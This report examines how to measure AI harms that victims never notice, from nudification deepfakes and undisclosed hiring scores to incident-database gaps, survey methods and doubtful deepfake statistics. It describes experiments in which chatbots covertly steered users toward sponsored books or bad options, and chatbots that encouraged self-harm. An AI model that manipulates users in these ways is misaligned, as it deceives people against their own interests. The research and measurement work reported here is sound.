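# Measuring AI harms whose victims never learn they were harmed

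## What is a harm that its victim never learns of?

Statistics on harm usually begin with a complaint, such as a victim's report to the police or a customer's letter to a regulator. Some harms done with AI never lead to a complaint because the victim doesn't find out about them. They include covert manipulation by chatbots, sexual or fraudulent impersonation with synthetic media (pictures, video and voices that AI generates), and profiling that nobody discloses to the person profiled. Criminologists and epidemiologists were trying to count hidden cases long before AI existed, and most of the vocabulary for the problem comes from them.

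A mild example is a chatbot that steers people toward sponsored products, often without their noticing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which frequent e-book readers chose a book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and told one version of the chatbot to promote them. Of the people who talked to that version, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to that version reported noticing any bias.

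In June 2024 Molly Kelley learned that someone she knew had put family photographs from social media through a "nudification" tool, which turns pictures of clothed people into sexual ones. The same person had targeted 80 or 85 other women, she said in The Star's *Minnesota considers blocking ‘nudify’ apps that use AI to make explicit images* (2025). The man kept the images only on his computer, according to The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so laws against sharing such pictures did not apply. Kelley's case is known because she found out, but a woman whose acquaintance made the same images and kept quiet would never see them or have any reason to suspect they existed.

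The third case is about hiring. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a company whose software ranks candidates for large employers. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold gathers data such as social media profiles and location, and scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". It also alleges that employers often discard low-scoring applicants before a person looks at them, and that applicants may not know Eightfold exists. The case began in a California state court and had a federal case number by April 2026, when the law firm Akin Gump summarised it in *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

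### What the victim does not know

The woman in the photograph does not know that anything has happened. The book buyer knows that a conversation took place but not that the adviser was working for someone else. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection but may not know its cause, or even that software was involved. Fortune (2026) described the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case as sick of applications "seemingly plummeting into a void".

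A person can be unaware that an event harmed them, that AI played a part in it, or that it happened at all, and these call for different remedies. If people know about the event but not that it harmed them, an interviewer can still ask about it (did a chatbot recommend something, and what did you buy?), and a researcher can look elsewhere for evidence of the harm. If they don't know that AI was involved, they may still complain, and the harm then appears in fraud or discrimination statistics without being linked to AI. If they don't know that the event happened, they will sincerely answer "no" to any question about it.

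People who don't realise that something harmed them may even be pleased with it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people, some of whom took advice from AI agents covertly instructed to steer them towards bad options. Depending on the agent and the type of decision, between 75.6% and 86.8% of those people called the manipulative agent helpful, so a satisfaction score would hardly have revealed the manipulation. Some people did become suspicious, and in the most suspicious group 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted.

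Impersonation has two victims, the person whose face or voice is copied and the person the copy deceives, and one may learn of the harm while the other does not. If a fraudster clones a bank employee's voice and talks a customer out of her savings, the customer will probably discover the theft, but the employee may never hear about it. When a fake video shows a well-known doctor recommending a useless supplement, someone will probably soon tell the doctor, while many of the buyers will likely go on believing the advertisement. Anyone counting victims of impersonation has to choose one group or count the two separately.

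### Known and dark figures

Criminologists call the offences that police and courts register the "known figure" and the rest the "dark figure". For AI harms, it makes sense to also include those recorded in public AI incident databases in the known figure, since few of these harms have their own police category.

Haverkamp (2020), in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*, divides the dark figure in two. The relative dark figure is the part that researchers can uncover by asking people, such as victims who never went to the police, offenders who answer anonymously, or witnesses to what happened to someone else. The absolute dark figure is what stays hidden even then, because the people involved don't regard the act as a crime, don't remember it, or won't tell anyone. Haverkamp notes that Birkel and colleagues use "absolute" only for acts that went completely unnoticed.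 Something close to that narrower sense fits covert AI harms better, because a reluctant witness might still talk to a more tactful interviewer, but someone who noticed nothing can't report it, however good the questionnaire. The absolute dark figure of these harms therefore consists mainly of cases that the victim never recognised.

Even when the victim doesn't know about a harm, someone else may. The man in Minnesota knew what he had made, and whoever writes a sales chatbot's instructions knows what they are. If the man had answered a survey of offenders honestly, his images would have moved from the absolute to the relative dark figure. This is plausible, since Haverkamp cites a study of violent couples in which offenders reported more assaults than victims did. But fear of prosecution keeps many offenders quiet, and companies have their own reasons for silence. The information still usually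 exists somewhere, in a folder or a server log, and much of the work of measuring these harms is obtaining it without the victim's help.

### From a harm to a record

A harm can fail to reach an incident database for several reasons. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a funnel with six filters, from detecting the harm to deciding whether a report fits the database's definitions, and point out that the biases at each filter multiply. For most purposes, a shorter sequence is enough: the harm occurs, somebody notices it, somebody attributes it to AI, somebody reports it, and an official or an editor records it.

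The numbers in the following table are invented, purely to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Share that gets through | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | | 10,000 |
| Somebody notices | 5% | 500 |
| Somebody attributes it to AI | 40% | 200 |
| Somebody reports it | 15% | 30 |
| An official or editor records it | 100% | 30 |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.003, or three records for every thousand harms. None of the shares looks absurdly low, except perhaps the first, but together they leave 9,970 of 10,000 harms unrecorded.

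Anyone who knew all the shares could work backwards from the 30 records to the total number of harms, since 30 ÷ 0.003 = 10,000. This is worth trying for ordinary under-reporting. An interviewer can ask people who noticed a harm whether they attributed it to AI and whether they reported it. Their answers give the 40% and the 15%, which implies 30 ÷ (0.40 × 0.15) = 500 noticed harms. But getting from 500 to 10,000 requires knowing what share of harms anyone notices, and the people who noticed can't supply that. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, the same 30 records would represent 50,000 harms, and at 0.5% they would represent 100,000.

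Estimating the total from reports is even harder if the noticed harms differ in kind from the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 10,000 harms are crude and people notice half of them, while the other 9,000 are so subtle that nobody notices any. People still notice 5% of harms overall, and there are still 30 records. If the offenders then drop the crude methods and double the subtle ones, there are 18,000 harms and no records. Multiplying zero records by the old multiplier of about 333, or by any other, gives an estimate of zero. When nobody notices the harms, reports can't be used to estimate the total, so the estimate has to start from another kind of evidence.

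Criminologists have made this mistake before. Adolphe Quetelet, who founded modern social statistics in the 19th century, assumed that the ratio of registered to unregistered crime differed little across offences. According to Haverkamp, the resulting "constant ratio law" lasted until the middle of the 20th century, when researchers began to ask people directly. In repeated surveys in the German city of Bochum, the ratio of reported to unreported offences stayed about the same for theft but changed for deliberate bodily injury. The researchers attributed part of the rise in registered injuries to victims' greater willingness to go to the police. In the invented example, a newspaper series that raised noticing from 5% to 10% would double the records to 60 even though the number of harms stayed the same.

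### What to count, and out of how many

"How common is it?" can mean several things. Incidence is the number of new harms in a stated period. Prevalence is the share of people, outputs or conversations affected in a stated period, and the period matters a good deal. The 19th cites an American health survey in which 1 in 10 women reported technology-facilitated sexual abuse in the past twelve months and 1 in 3 over their lifetimes. (The category is broad: it runs from unsolicited explicit pictures to deepfakes, and of course it only catches women who knew.)

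Anyone counting these harms also needs to state the unit. The Minnesota case involved one offender, about 80 victims and an unknown number of images, made on an unknown number of occasions. The number of victims can remain unknown even when the count of outputs is very large, as with the estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women that the chatbot Grok posted in nine days.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, and it is the denominator of a rate. Without it, nobody can tell whether a system has become more dangerous or is just used more. Mengesha and colleagues use a template question: among a given group with a given exposure, how many harmful events occur per period? They apply it to conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a harm they consider too private for incident reports to capture. They estimate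 that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the AI encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million and 4 million of these, respectively. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds, while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%.

Both statements can be true, and a regulator would want to know both, but the rate deserves some suspicion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the exposure by the share of bad answers that OpenAI had published for its own models. The falling rate therefore restates OpenAI's result and applies it to other companies' chatbots. OpenAI had also measured that share on "challenging" conversations, and the share in ordinary ones may well be lower.

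Choosing a denominator is also awkward for covert harms. In voice-clone fraud, one could divide by everyone who might get such a call or only by the people fraudsters actually called. Mengesha and colleagues had to use the first, which they called a weak denominator. Dividing by the second would measure the danger much better, but attackers don't publish their call lists, and people who mistook a cloned voice for the real one can't report that they were targeted.

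### If nothing bad follows

Kelley says the harm of a sexual deepfake occurs "at creation", before anyone else has looked at it. Somebody might object that a file nobody sees makes no difference to anyone's life. Researchers who study manipulation have the same disagreement and have named its two sides.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm, building on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024). A manipulator does process harm by getting around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, instead of offering reasons she can weigh. On this view manipulation "always creates process harm", even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm also requires that the person change a belief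 or an action, and that the change go against her own interest.

One argument for counting process harm is that the person has lost a decision that was hers, whether or not she ends up worse off. American credit-reporting law has tended to reflect this view for half a century. It gives people a chance to inspect and correct a report before they lose a job over it. The complaint against Eightfold quotes the 1969 Senate report, which says that a person who is not informed "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him". Counting process harm is also practical, because an evaluator can observe a model's manipulative messages before release, when there are no outcomes yet. Akbulut and colleagues add that a loss too small to matter to any one person may be large across a society.

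The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". This limit is understandable, because advertisers and friends also push people in ways that bypass reflection, and counting every loaded adjective would obscure the cases that ruin somebody's life. It is also hard to say what a regulator should repair if the person is no worse off and never minds.

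The book experiment gives the sceptics only limited support. Salvi and colleagues offered every participant a dollar in place of the chosen book, and people whom the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as anyone else. Most of those who kept their books did so even after the researchers revealed which ones were sponsored. But only about a third of participants preferred their book to the dollar to begin with, so the test provides little evidence about the majority. Some people evidently did mind once they knew, because the share of steered participants who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points after the revelation, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points among users of the search page. Even that drop doesn't cleanly measure the harm of concealment, since it was just as large in a group whom the researchers had warned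 in advance.

Process harm therefore seems worth counting, but separately. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds, so nobody can yet convert a count of manipulative messages into a count of people left worse off.

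## What do incident databases and complaint counts leave out?

Most of the count of known AI harms comes from three public collections. Volunteers send cases to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. All three depend on someone, usually a journalist, having already made a harm public.

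### How a harm becomes an entry

Contributors to the AI Incident Database mostly submit news articles, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. Just 123 named people sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of them pass on articles they come across rather than searching for cases, so the database partly reflects what a hundred or so people happen to read.

The OECD's monitor covers far more news, but it has no other source. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then go through about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep between 10 and 30. The monitor attaches new articles to an event for four days, and later articles will probably enter as a separate event. This works for a sudden event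 such as a car crash, but a chatbot that nudges its users towards sponsored products does nothing on any particular day that a reporter could cover.

Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that would almost certainly never enter an incident database. A credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No single applicant has the money to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. Even among harms that reach the press, coverage is a poor guide to frequency. Raza (2026) points out in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that one fake video of a head of state gets international reporting, while voice-clone scams and sexual images that people make of their peers appear mainly in periodic summaries.

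*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of children in these databases, has the same limits. The researchers coded 1,331 incidents involving people under 18: 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to the child, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against reading these counts as a ranking of what actually happens to children. They think the databases undercount subtle persuasion and emotional dependency because such harms "accumulate privately and rarely generate a discrete reportable event". They inferred this from how reporting works, since they had no independent count of persuasion to compare with. But it is hard to see how they could be wrong, because they defined an incident as a discrete event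 or episode that had become public.

When an incident database does include a slow harm, it is often because the harm ended in a sudden event. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who spent months in a relationship with a chatbot character and then died by suicide. They coded the harm as loss of life. If he had kept talking to the chatbot and grown more dependent on it, the case would probably not have been recorded.

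The way incidents are coded can also hide harms. The codebook has a category for impersonation of an individual, but none of the 1,331 incidents is in it, even though some involved sexualised AI fakes of real girls. Each incident got only one code for harm to the individual, and those cases went under sexualisation.

### Counts without a denominator

Even if the databases caught every harm, they would not give a rate of harm, because they don't record exposure. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that this is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

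Hiring is Santoro's most useful example of covert harms. By one estimate he cites, 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and more than 90% of employers with such software rely on it for the first cut. Those figures count companies, but the denominator for a rate of harm should be the number of individual decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose and no regulator tracks. In a case like the one against Eightfold, the numerator, the number of harms, is also missing.

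A hospital could calculate its rate of AI harm by dividing the number of patients harmed by the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to an output, or the number of patients whose care involved AI. The rate depends heavily on this choice. In a hypothetical month with 10 patients harmed, 100,000 outputs, 5,000 such decisions and 1,000 such patients, it would be 0.01%, 0.2% or 1%.

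Researchers have had to improvise measures for deepfakes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the number of "stars" that people had given to eight open-source software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. Stars probably reflect interest in the tools, but they indicate much less about how many fakes people made with them, and nothing about fakes made with commercial apps.

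### A framework that allows for declining to answer

Mengesha and colleagues try to turn raw counts into something a regulator could use. They begin with a "monitoring question", a template that covers group, exposure, event and period. To fill it in, the analyst must decide, for instance, whether a chatbot that talks to one user for a month counts once or thirty times. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the trends. They call the risk "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both growing, and "mitigating" if exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls, even though total harms may still be rising.

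The analyst also assigns each estimate a tier based on its evidence. In tier 1, she takes the number directly from an authoritative source. In tier 2, she combines partial sources, and in tier 3, she asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of a hundred, she assigns tier 4 and gives no estimate. The weaker of the two estimates limits confidence in the final classification.

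The method works best on self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and there were 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. That looks alarming until one divides by the distance driven, which rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. (The mileage for 2025 is partly an extrapolation, so this rests on tier 2 evidence.)

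Mengesha and colleagues did not classify wrongful arrests that follow a facial-recognition error. Campaigners have documented only a few such arrests a year. Seven federal agencies made about 60,000 facial-recognition searches over several years, and nobody systematically counts the searches by state and local police, who make most of them. The public record is not enough to determine where the number of wrongful arrests falls between the few documented cases and the number of searches.

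Declining to estimate seems right for many covert harms, and a regulator can learn from it which data to demand. But the rule is weak when nobody notices the harm, because it relies on experts knowing how uncertain they should be. Experts who have seen only the cases that were noticed could agree on a narrow range and all be wrong.

### The self-harm count

Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm on usage figures. They got very different results when they looked for the same harm in the incident databases.

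| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, harms as a language model counted them | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, harms left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate from usage figures | 2.4 million | 4 million |

For the top row, a language model searched the AI Incident Database and estimated a range for the number of harms in each matching entry. It found two entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. The other three were "composite narratives", which are stories about a general pattern. One of these, a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters,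 added little to the total.

Nearly the whole jump came from two entries. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other was about an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that appeared to be designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms. Users who show signs of suicidal thoughts could get a bad answer but may have got a good one, so counting them measures exposure, which the framework is meant to keep separate from harm. Similarly, the existence of a chatbot character doesn't show that anyone has talked to it.

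Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a "hard lower bound", reasoning that the true number can't be smaller than the number already recorded. That holds for the two suicides in 2024, but not for a total that may include thousands of people whom a chatbot answered well. Under their procedure, the analyst should also abstain if either period has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two. They did not base their estimate on the count, but they do say the count points in the same direction, which is more than it can support.

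The unit of counting is also a problem for harms other than self-harm. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* is a single entry for about three million images. In a graph of incidents per month, it would count the same as an entry for one wrongful arrest.

Even the estimate from usage figures leaves the trend fairly uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations that assumed each harm figure could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, which they chose by judgement. "Mitigating" got a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. Under these assumptions, the rate of harm per conversation in 2025 could have been anything from about 0.2 to 1.7 times the 2024 rate.

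### Do trends survive the gaps?

Mengesha and colleagues respond to much of this by arguing that a source that misses most harms can still show the trend correctly if its bias is stable, because the bias cancels out when one compares two periods.

The algebra is simple. If a database records a share d of the H harms that occur, it holds d × H of them, and the ratio between two years is

(d₂ ÷ d₁) × (H₂ ÷ H₁).

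If d is the same in both years, the first bracket equals 1 and the recorded trend is the true trend, even if d is only 0.3%. The argument therefore depends on d being constant, much as Quetelet's argument about crime did.

Records of covert harms can fall even as the harms increase, because people notice a smaller share of fakes as the fakes get better. A computer scientist who studies deepfakes writes in Fortune (2025) that they can now reliably fool non-experts in low-resolution video calls and on social media. If harms tripled while the share that people notice dropped from 5% to 1%, the number of records would fall by 40% (3 × 0.2 = 0.6). Growing press interest in AI would tend to increase the number of records, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, and the records can't show which is stronger.

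The databases also change. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models, and has been re-annotating earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, some of any rise in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025 may come from the new classifier. The estimate from usage figures has a similar problem because it applies OpenAI's error rates to all chatbots. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the unmeasured part of the market roughly doubled.

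Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's trend in self-driving car collisions with a nearly full count. California requires companies that test these cars to report collisions within ten days. If the database missed a constant share of the collisions, its monthly numbers should rise and fall with the state's. They barely did between January 2019 and February 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and shifting the series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.2. An algorithm that detects turning points found five in the state's numbers, only two of which also appeared in the database's.

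Some of this is noise. The database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in about half the months, so even a stable bias would have produced an uneven series. The state also counts minor bumps that no newspaper would report. Still, car crashes are among the most visible AI harms, and it would be surprising if the database tracked the trend more accurately for a harm that victims don't notice.

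### Complaints to the authorities

Complaint counts at least don't depend on journalists. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports of online fraud from the public and publishes totals every April. Its report on 2025 was the first to have a section on AI. According to a summary by Mengesha and colleagues, about 4,400 of roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints (6%) "included references to AI". Those complaints accounted for $632 million of the $8.65 billion in reported losses.

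A complaint gets a label like this only if it mentions AI, which presumably requires the victim to have suspected that AI was involved. About 62,000 of the same complaints concerned "pig butchering", a kind of cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI associates with synthetic media. If all of them involved AI, the share would be at least 85%. Nobody knows where the true share falls between 6% and 85%, and counting complaints more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

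Many victims never complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research finding that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints). Multiplying complaints by about 20 to account for this gives an estimate of about 1.24 million American victims of pig butchering in 2025. However, the surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, and people who lose their savings may complain more readily than people who lose fifty dollars. The estimate also excludes victims who did not know they had been defrauded.

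Counts under this label can't yet establish a trend either. Raza reports that complaints flagged for synthetic media grew more than tenfold over the years for which the FBI has figures. Some of that growth may be real, but some may come from victims and officials learning to recognise deepfakes, which would change d in the formula above. Raza also notes that some voice-clone fraud is counted as business email compromise, an older category for criminals who pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.

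British police figures also miss victims who don't know they were harmed. Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) reproduces a question asking the Home Office how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police in England and Wales had recorded. The minister, Sarah Jones, pointed to published figures on threats to share intimate photographs or films. That offence isn't specific to deepfakes, and victims of a threat nearly always know about it.

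### Eight million deepfakes

Where records are this thin, people can repeat a single large number widely. British officials have repeatedly said that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. An early version of the claim appears in the UK Government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, which the trade site Biometric Update covered in February 2025. It gives the figure as "a projected eight million", a forecast for a year that had barely begun, with no source or method.

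A year later the Home Office changed the wording. On 5 February 2026, the UK Government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* said eight million deepfakes were "estimated to have been shared" in 2025. Two weeks later, the UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated flatly that around eight million "were shared". Neither page mentions a count made in between.

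The same two numbers are also attributed to DeepStrike, a cybersecurity firm, and it isn't clear who took them from whom. Accounts differ on what DeepStrike measured. Salivio (2026), in *Deepfake boom fuels relentless wave of celebrity scams*, describes a projection of files produced, while Fortune describes an estimate of deepfakes online and adds that annual growth was nearing 900%. That rate can't be right for these numbers, because going from 500,000 to 8 million in two years means quadrupling each year, which is 300% growth. At 900% a year, the total would have reached 50 million.

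The eight million may come from an assumed growth rate. DeepMedia's *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), a slide presentation by a company that sells deepfake detection, says that AI-generated content was doubling every three to six months. Starting from 500,000, doubling every six months for two years gives exactly 8 million. The match could be a coincidence, and no document connects the presentation to the government's figure. If the figure was calculated this way, doubling every three months instead would have given 128 million.

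None of these documents describes a sample or a detector, or defines "shared". Unless somebody publishes these details, the eight million figure is best read as a forecast from early 2025 or before, and can't be a baseline for judging whether later measures against deepfakes have worked.

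## Can surveys count harms that people did not notice?

Complaints and news reports exist only if somebody comes forward. In a victim survey, researchers instead ask a sample of the population whether a particular thing happened to them in a stated period, then use the share who say yes to estimate the total for the whole population. People who saw no point in going to the police will often report what happened on an anonymous questionnaire, so these surveys reveal much of the relative dark figure.

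What people report in a survey depends a good deal on the questionnaire's design. Haverkamp reports that people disclose sexual offences more readily on paper or online than to an interviewer. People also misdate events. Someone who lost money in November 2024 may mistakenly place the loss in 2025. This error, called telescoping, tends to inflate the count of serious events because people remember those best. Better questions can help people report the harms they know about, but not the ones they never noticed.

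### The Gallup survey of scams

For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the polling company questioned 5,173 American adults between 8 January and 18 February 2026. They belong to a standing panel that Gallup recruits mostly by dialling random telephone numbers, so nobody can join just by volunteering. Gallup asked whether, during 2025, a scammer had deceived them or anyone in their household "into losing money or providing access to a financial account". It then asked who the victim was and how much the costliest scam had taken. (Banks, a telephone company and Meta, among others, helped to pay for the survey.)

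Of these adults, 5.8% said they had personally lost money to a scam, which Gallup puts at about 15 million people. It calculated the total loss from that share, the number of American adults and the average loss:

0.058 × 267.2 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion.

The number of victims is fairly reliable as a count of people who know they lost money. Gallup's margin of error of 1.6 percentage points applies to shares near 50%. For a share of 5.8%, the same sample gives a margin of about 0.75 points, which puts the number of victims between 13.5 and 17.5 million. The total loss is much less certain, with a 95% interval from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few large losses dominate the average. The median loss among all the scams respondents described was $500.

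Consumers reported $16 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission in fiscal year 2025, less than a quarter of Gallup's estimate. According to the respondents, victims had reported only 13% of the scams to the commission or to federal law enforcement. The share was 3% for scams under $125 and 20% for those of $2,000 or more.

A survey's wording can change its result more than sampling error does. In the Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025), 33% of American adults reported experiencing a scam in the prior year, more than five times Gallup's share. "Experiencing" a scam presumably includes recognizing one and losing nothing, whereas Gallup counted only people who lost money.

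Gallup's 5.8% leaves out anyone who still hasn't noticed the deception, such as a buyer who believes in the fake doctor's supplement.

### How many victims recognise AI?

Gallup also asked what the scams had involved, and 12% of the answers included "AI or a deepfake". That is roughly 57 of the 472 people who described a scam on themselves or someone in their household, and the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. In about four cases out of ten, the respondent was not the person the scammer had deceived. Respondents judged for themselves whether AI had played a part, which Gallup warns may be hard to tell.

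Several experiments have measured how hard it is for people to detect AI-generated voices, faces and video. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 listeners a mixture of real voices and clones made with a cheap commercial service. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) uses judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 young adults, who saw each face for under three seconds and heard each voice once. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports 87 viewers' judgements of video.

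| Experiment | Material | AI recognised as AI (sensitivity) | Real accepted as real (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 71% | 64% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voices | 51% | 56% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces | 57% | 74% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Video made from text prompts | 43% | 64% |

Random guessing would score 50% in both columns. People miss many fakes and mistake a large share of real voices and faces for AI, so a victim's judgement can be wrong in either direction.

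These error rates don't carry over directly to scam victims. Listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues called about a third of real voices AI. If Gallup's respondents had judged the same way, about a third would have blamed AI even if no scammer had used it, but only 12% did. This is probably because participants in an experiment know some of the material is fake and have to pick an answer, while someone answering the phone has no such warning. Ivory and colleagues suspect that people catch considerably fewer fakes when nobody has primed them to be suspicious.

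Barrington and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes closer to a scam call. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners took them for the same person about 80% of the time. But the voices belonged to strangers, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to a listener who knows the speaker well. Familiarity may therefore protect some parents from a fake call by their child, but it would not help a customer called by a fake bank clerk whose voice they don't know.

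Two further reasons suggest that 12% is too low. First, the victims in Gallup's survey are the people the scam worked on. Anyone who recognised a clone during the call would probably have hung up and lost nothing, so convincing fakes are overrepresented among the successful scams. Second, 40% of the scams involved a website that collected financial or personal information. If a language model wrote the text on such a site, the victim would have seen little sign of it.

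People also sometimes mistake human voices for AI. In the listening game, players accepted real voices as real 72.7% of the time in 2021 but only 64.1% of the time later, which Müller and Choong attribute to growing suspicion of all recordings. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested only 22 listeners, using scripts like those telephone scammers read. Most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI and six of the eight AI recordings for human. A victim who has read about voice cloning may well blame it for a call that a human impostor made.

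Different situations can produce the same 12%. Suppose 50% of scams involve AI, victims recognise it in 20% of those, and they wrongly suspect it in 4% of the others: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. Now suppose only 4% involve AI, victims recognise it in 60% of those, and they wrongly suspect it in 10% of the others: 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.12. The first situation seems closer to the truth, for the reasons above, but Gallup's result is consistent with both. To correct the 12% for these errors, an analyst would need error rates for scam victims rather than for volunteers in a listening test.

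### Asking the people who did it

Offenders know about the harm even if the victim does not, and they lie less than one might expect. Haverkamp cites a Freiburg study in which researchers compared pupils' answers about their own delinquency and police contacts with police records and found that the pupils had answered correctly.

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 about sexual deepfake videos, covering both victims and perpetrators. Of the respondents, 2.2% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share such a video of them, and 1.8% admitted doing one of these things to someone else.

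Survey answers can suggest which harms victims miss. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 1.2% of respondents said that somebody had made a deepfake of them, and 1.3% that somebody had posted or sent one. A deepfake has to be made before it can be posted, so the true share for making should be at least as high as the share for posting, and probably a good deal higher, since some makers keep what they make. The reported share is probably too low because most victims learn of a video only when somebody shares it or threatens them with it. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which covers real as well as fake images, is consistent with this. Threats were the most commonly reported form of abuse, and the making of altered images was the least commonly reported.

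The questionnaire narrowed the count further. Respondents first had to report an experience with altered images, then say that it involved a video and that the video was a deepfake. A woman who knew that someone had "nudified" her photograph, as Molly Kelley did, would have been excluded at the second question because the image was not a video.

Offenders' answers could in principle be used to estimate how many victims are unaware. In the same survey, 1.0% of adults said they had made a sexual deepfake. If each of them had targeted three different adults in the same population, and no two had chosen the same person, 3% of adults would be victims. Only 1.2% reported being victims, so more than half of victims would not know. The number three is only an illustration. A real estimate would require asking makers how many people they had targeted, leaving out celebrities, and allowing for makers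 who deny it and victims targeted by more than one maker. But asking offenders is one of the few ways a survey could estimate the absolute dark figure.

A newer survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States covers photographs as well (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*). According to Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, and 18% had deliberately looked at some.

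This figure can't be read as an increase from 1.8%, because the two surveys covered different countries and used different definitions. The American share was 2.6% in both. The newer survey also counted photographs, so one would expect a higher share even if behaviour hadn't changed. Different firms recruited the respondents, and that alone could hide a real increase.

### Randomised response

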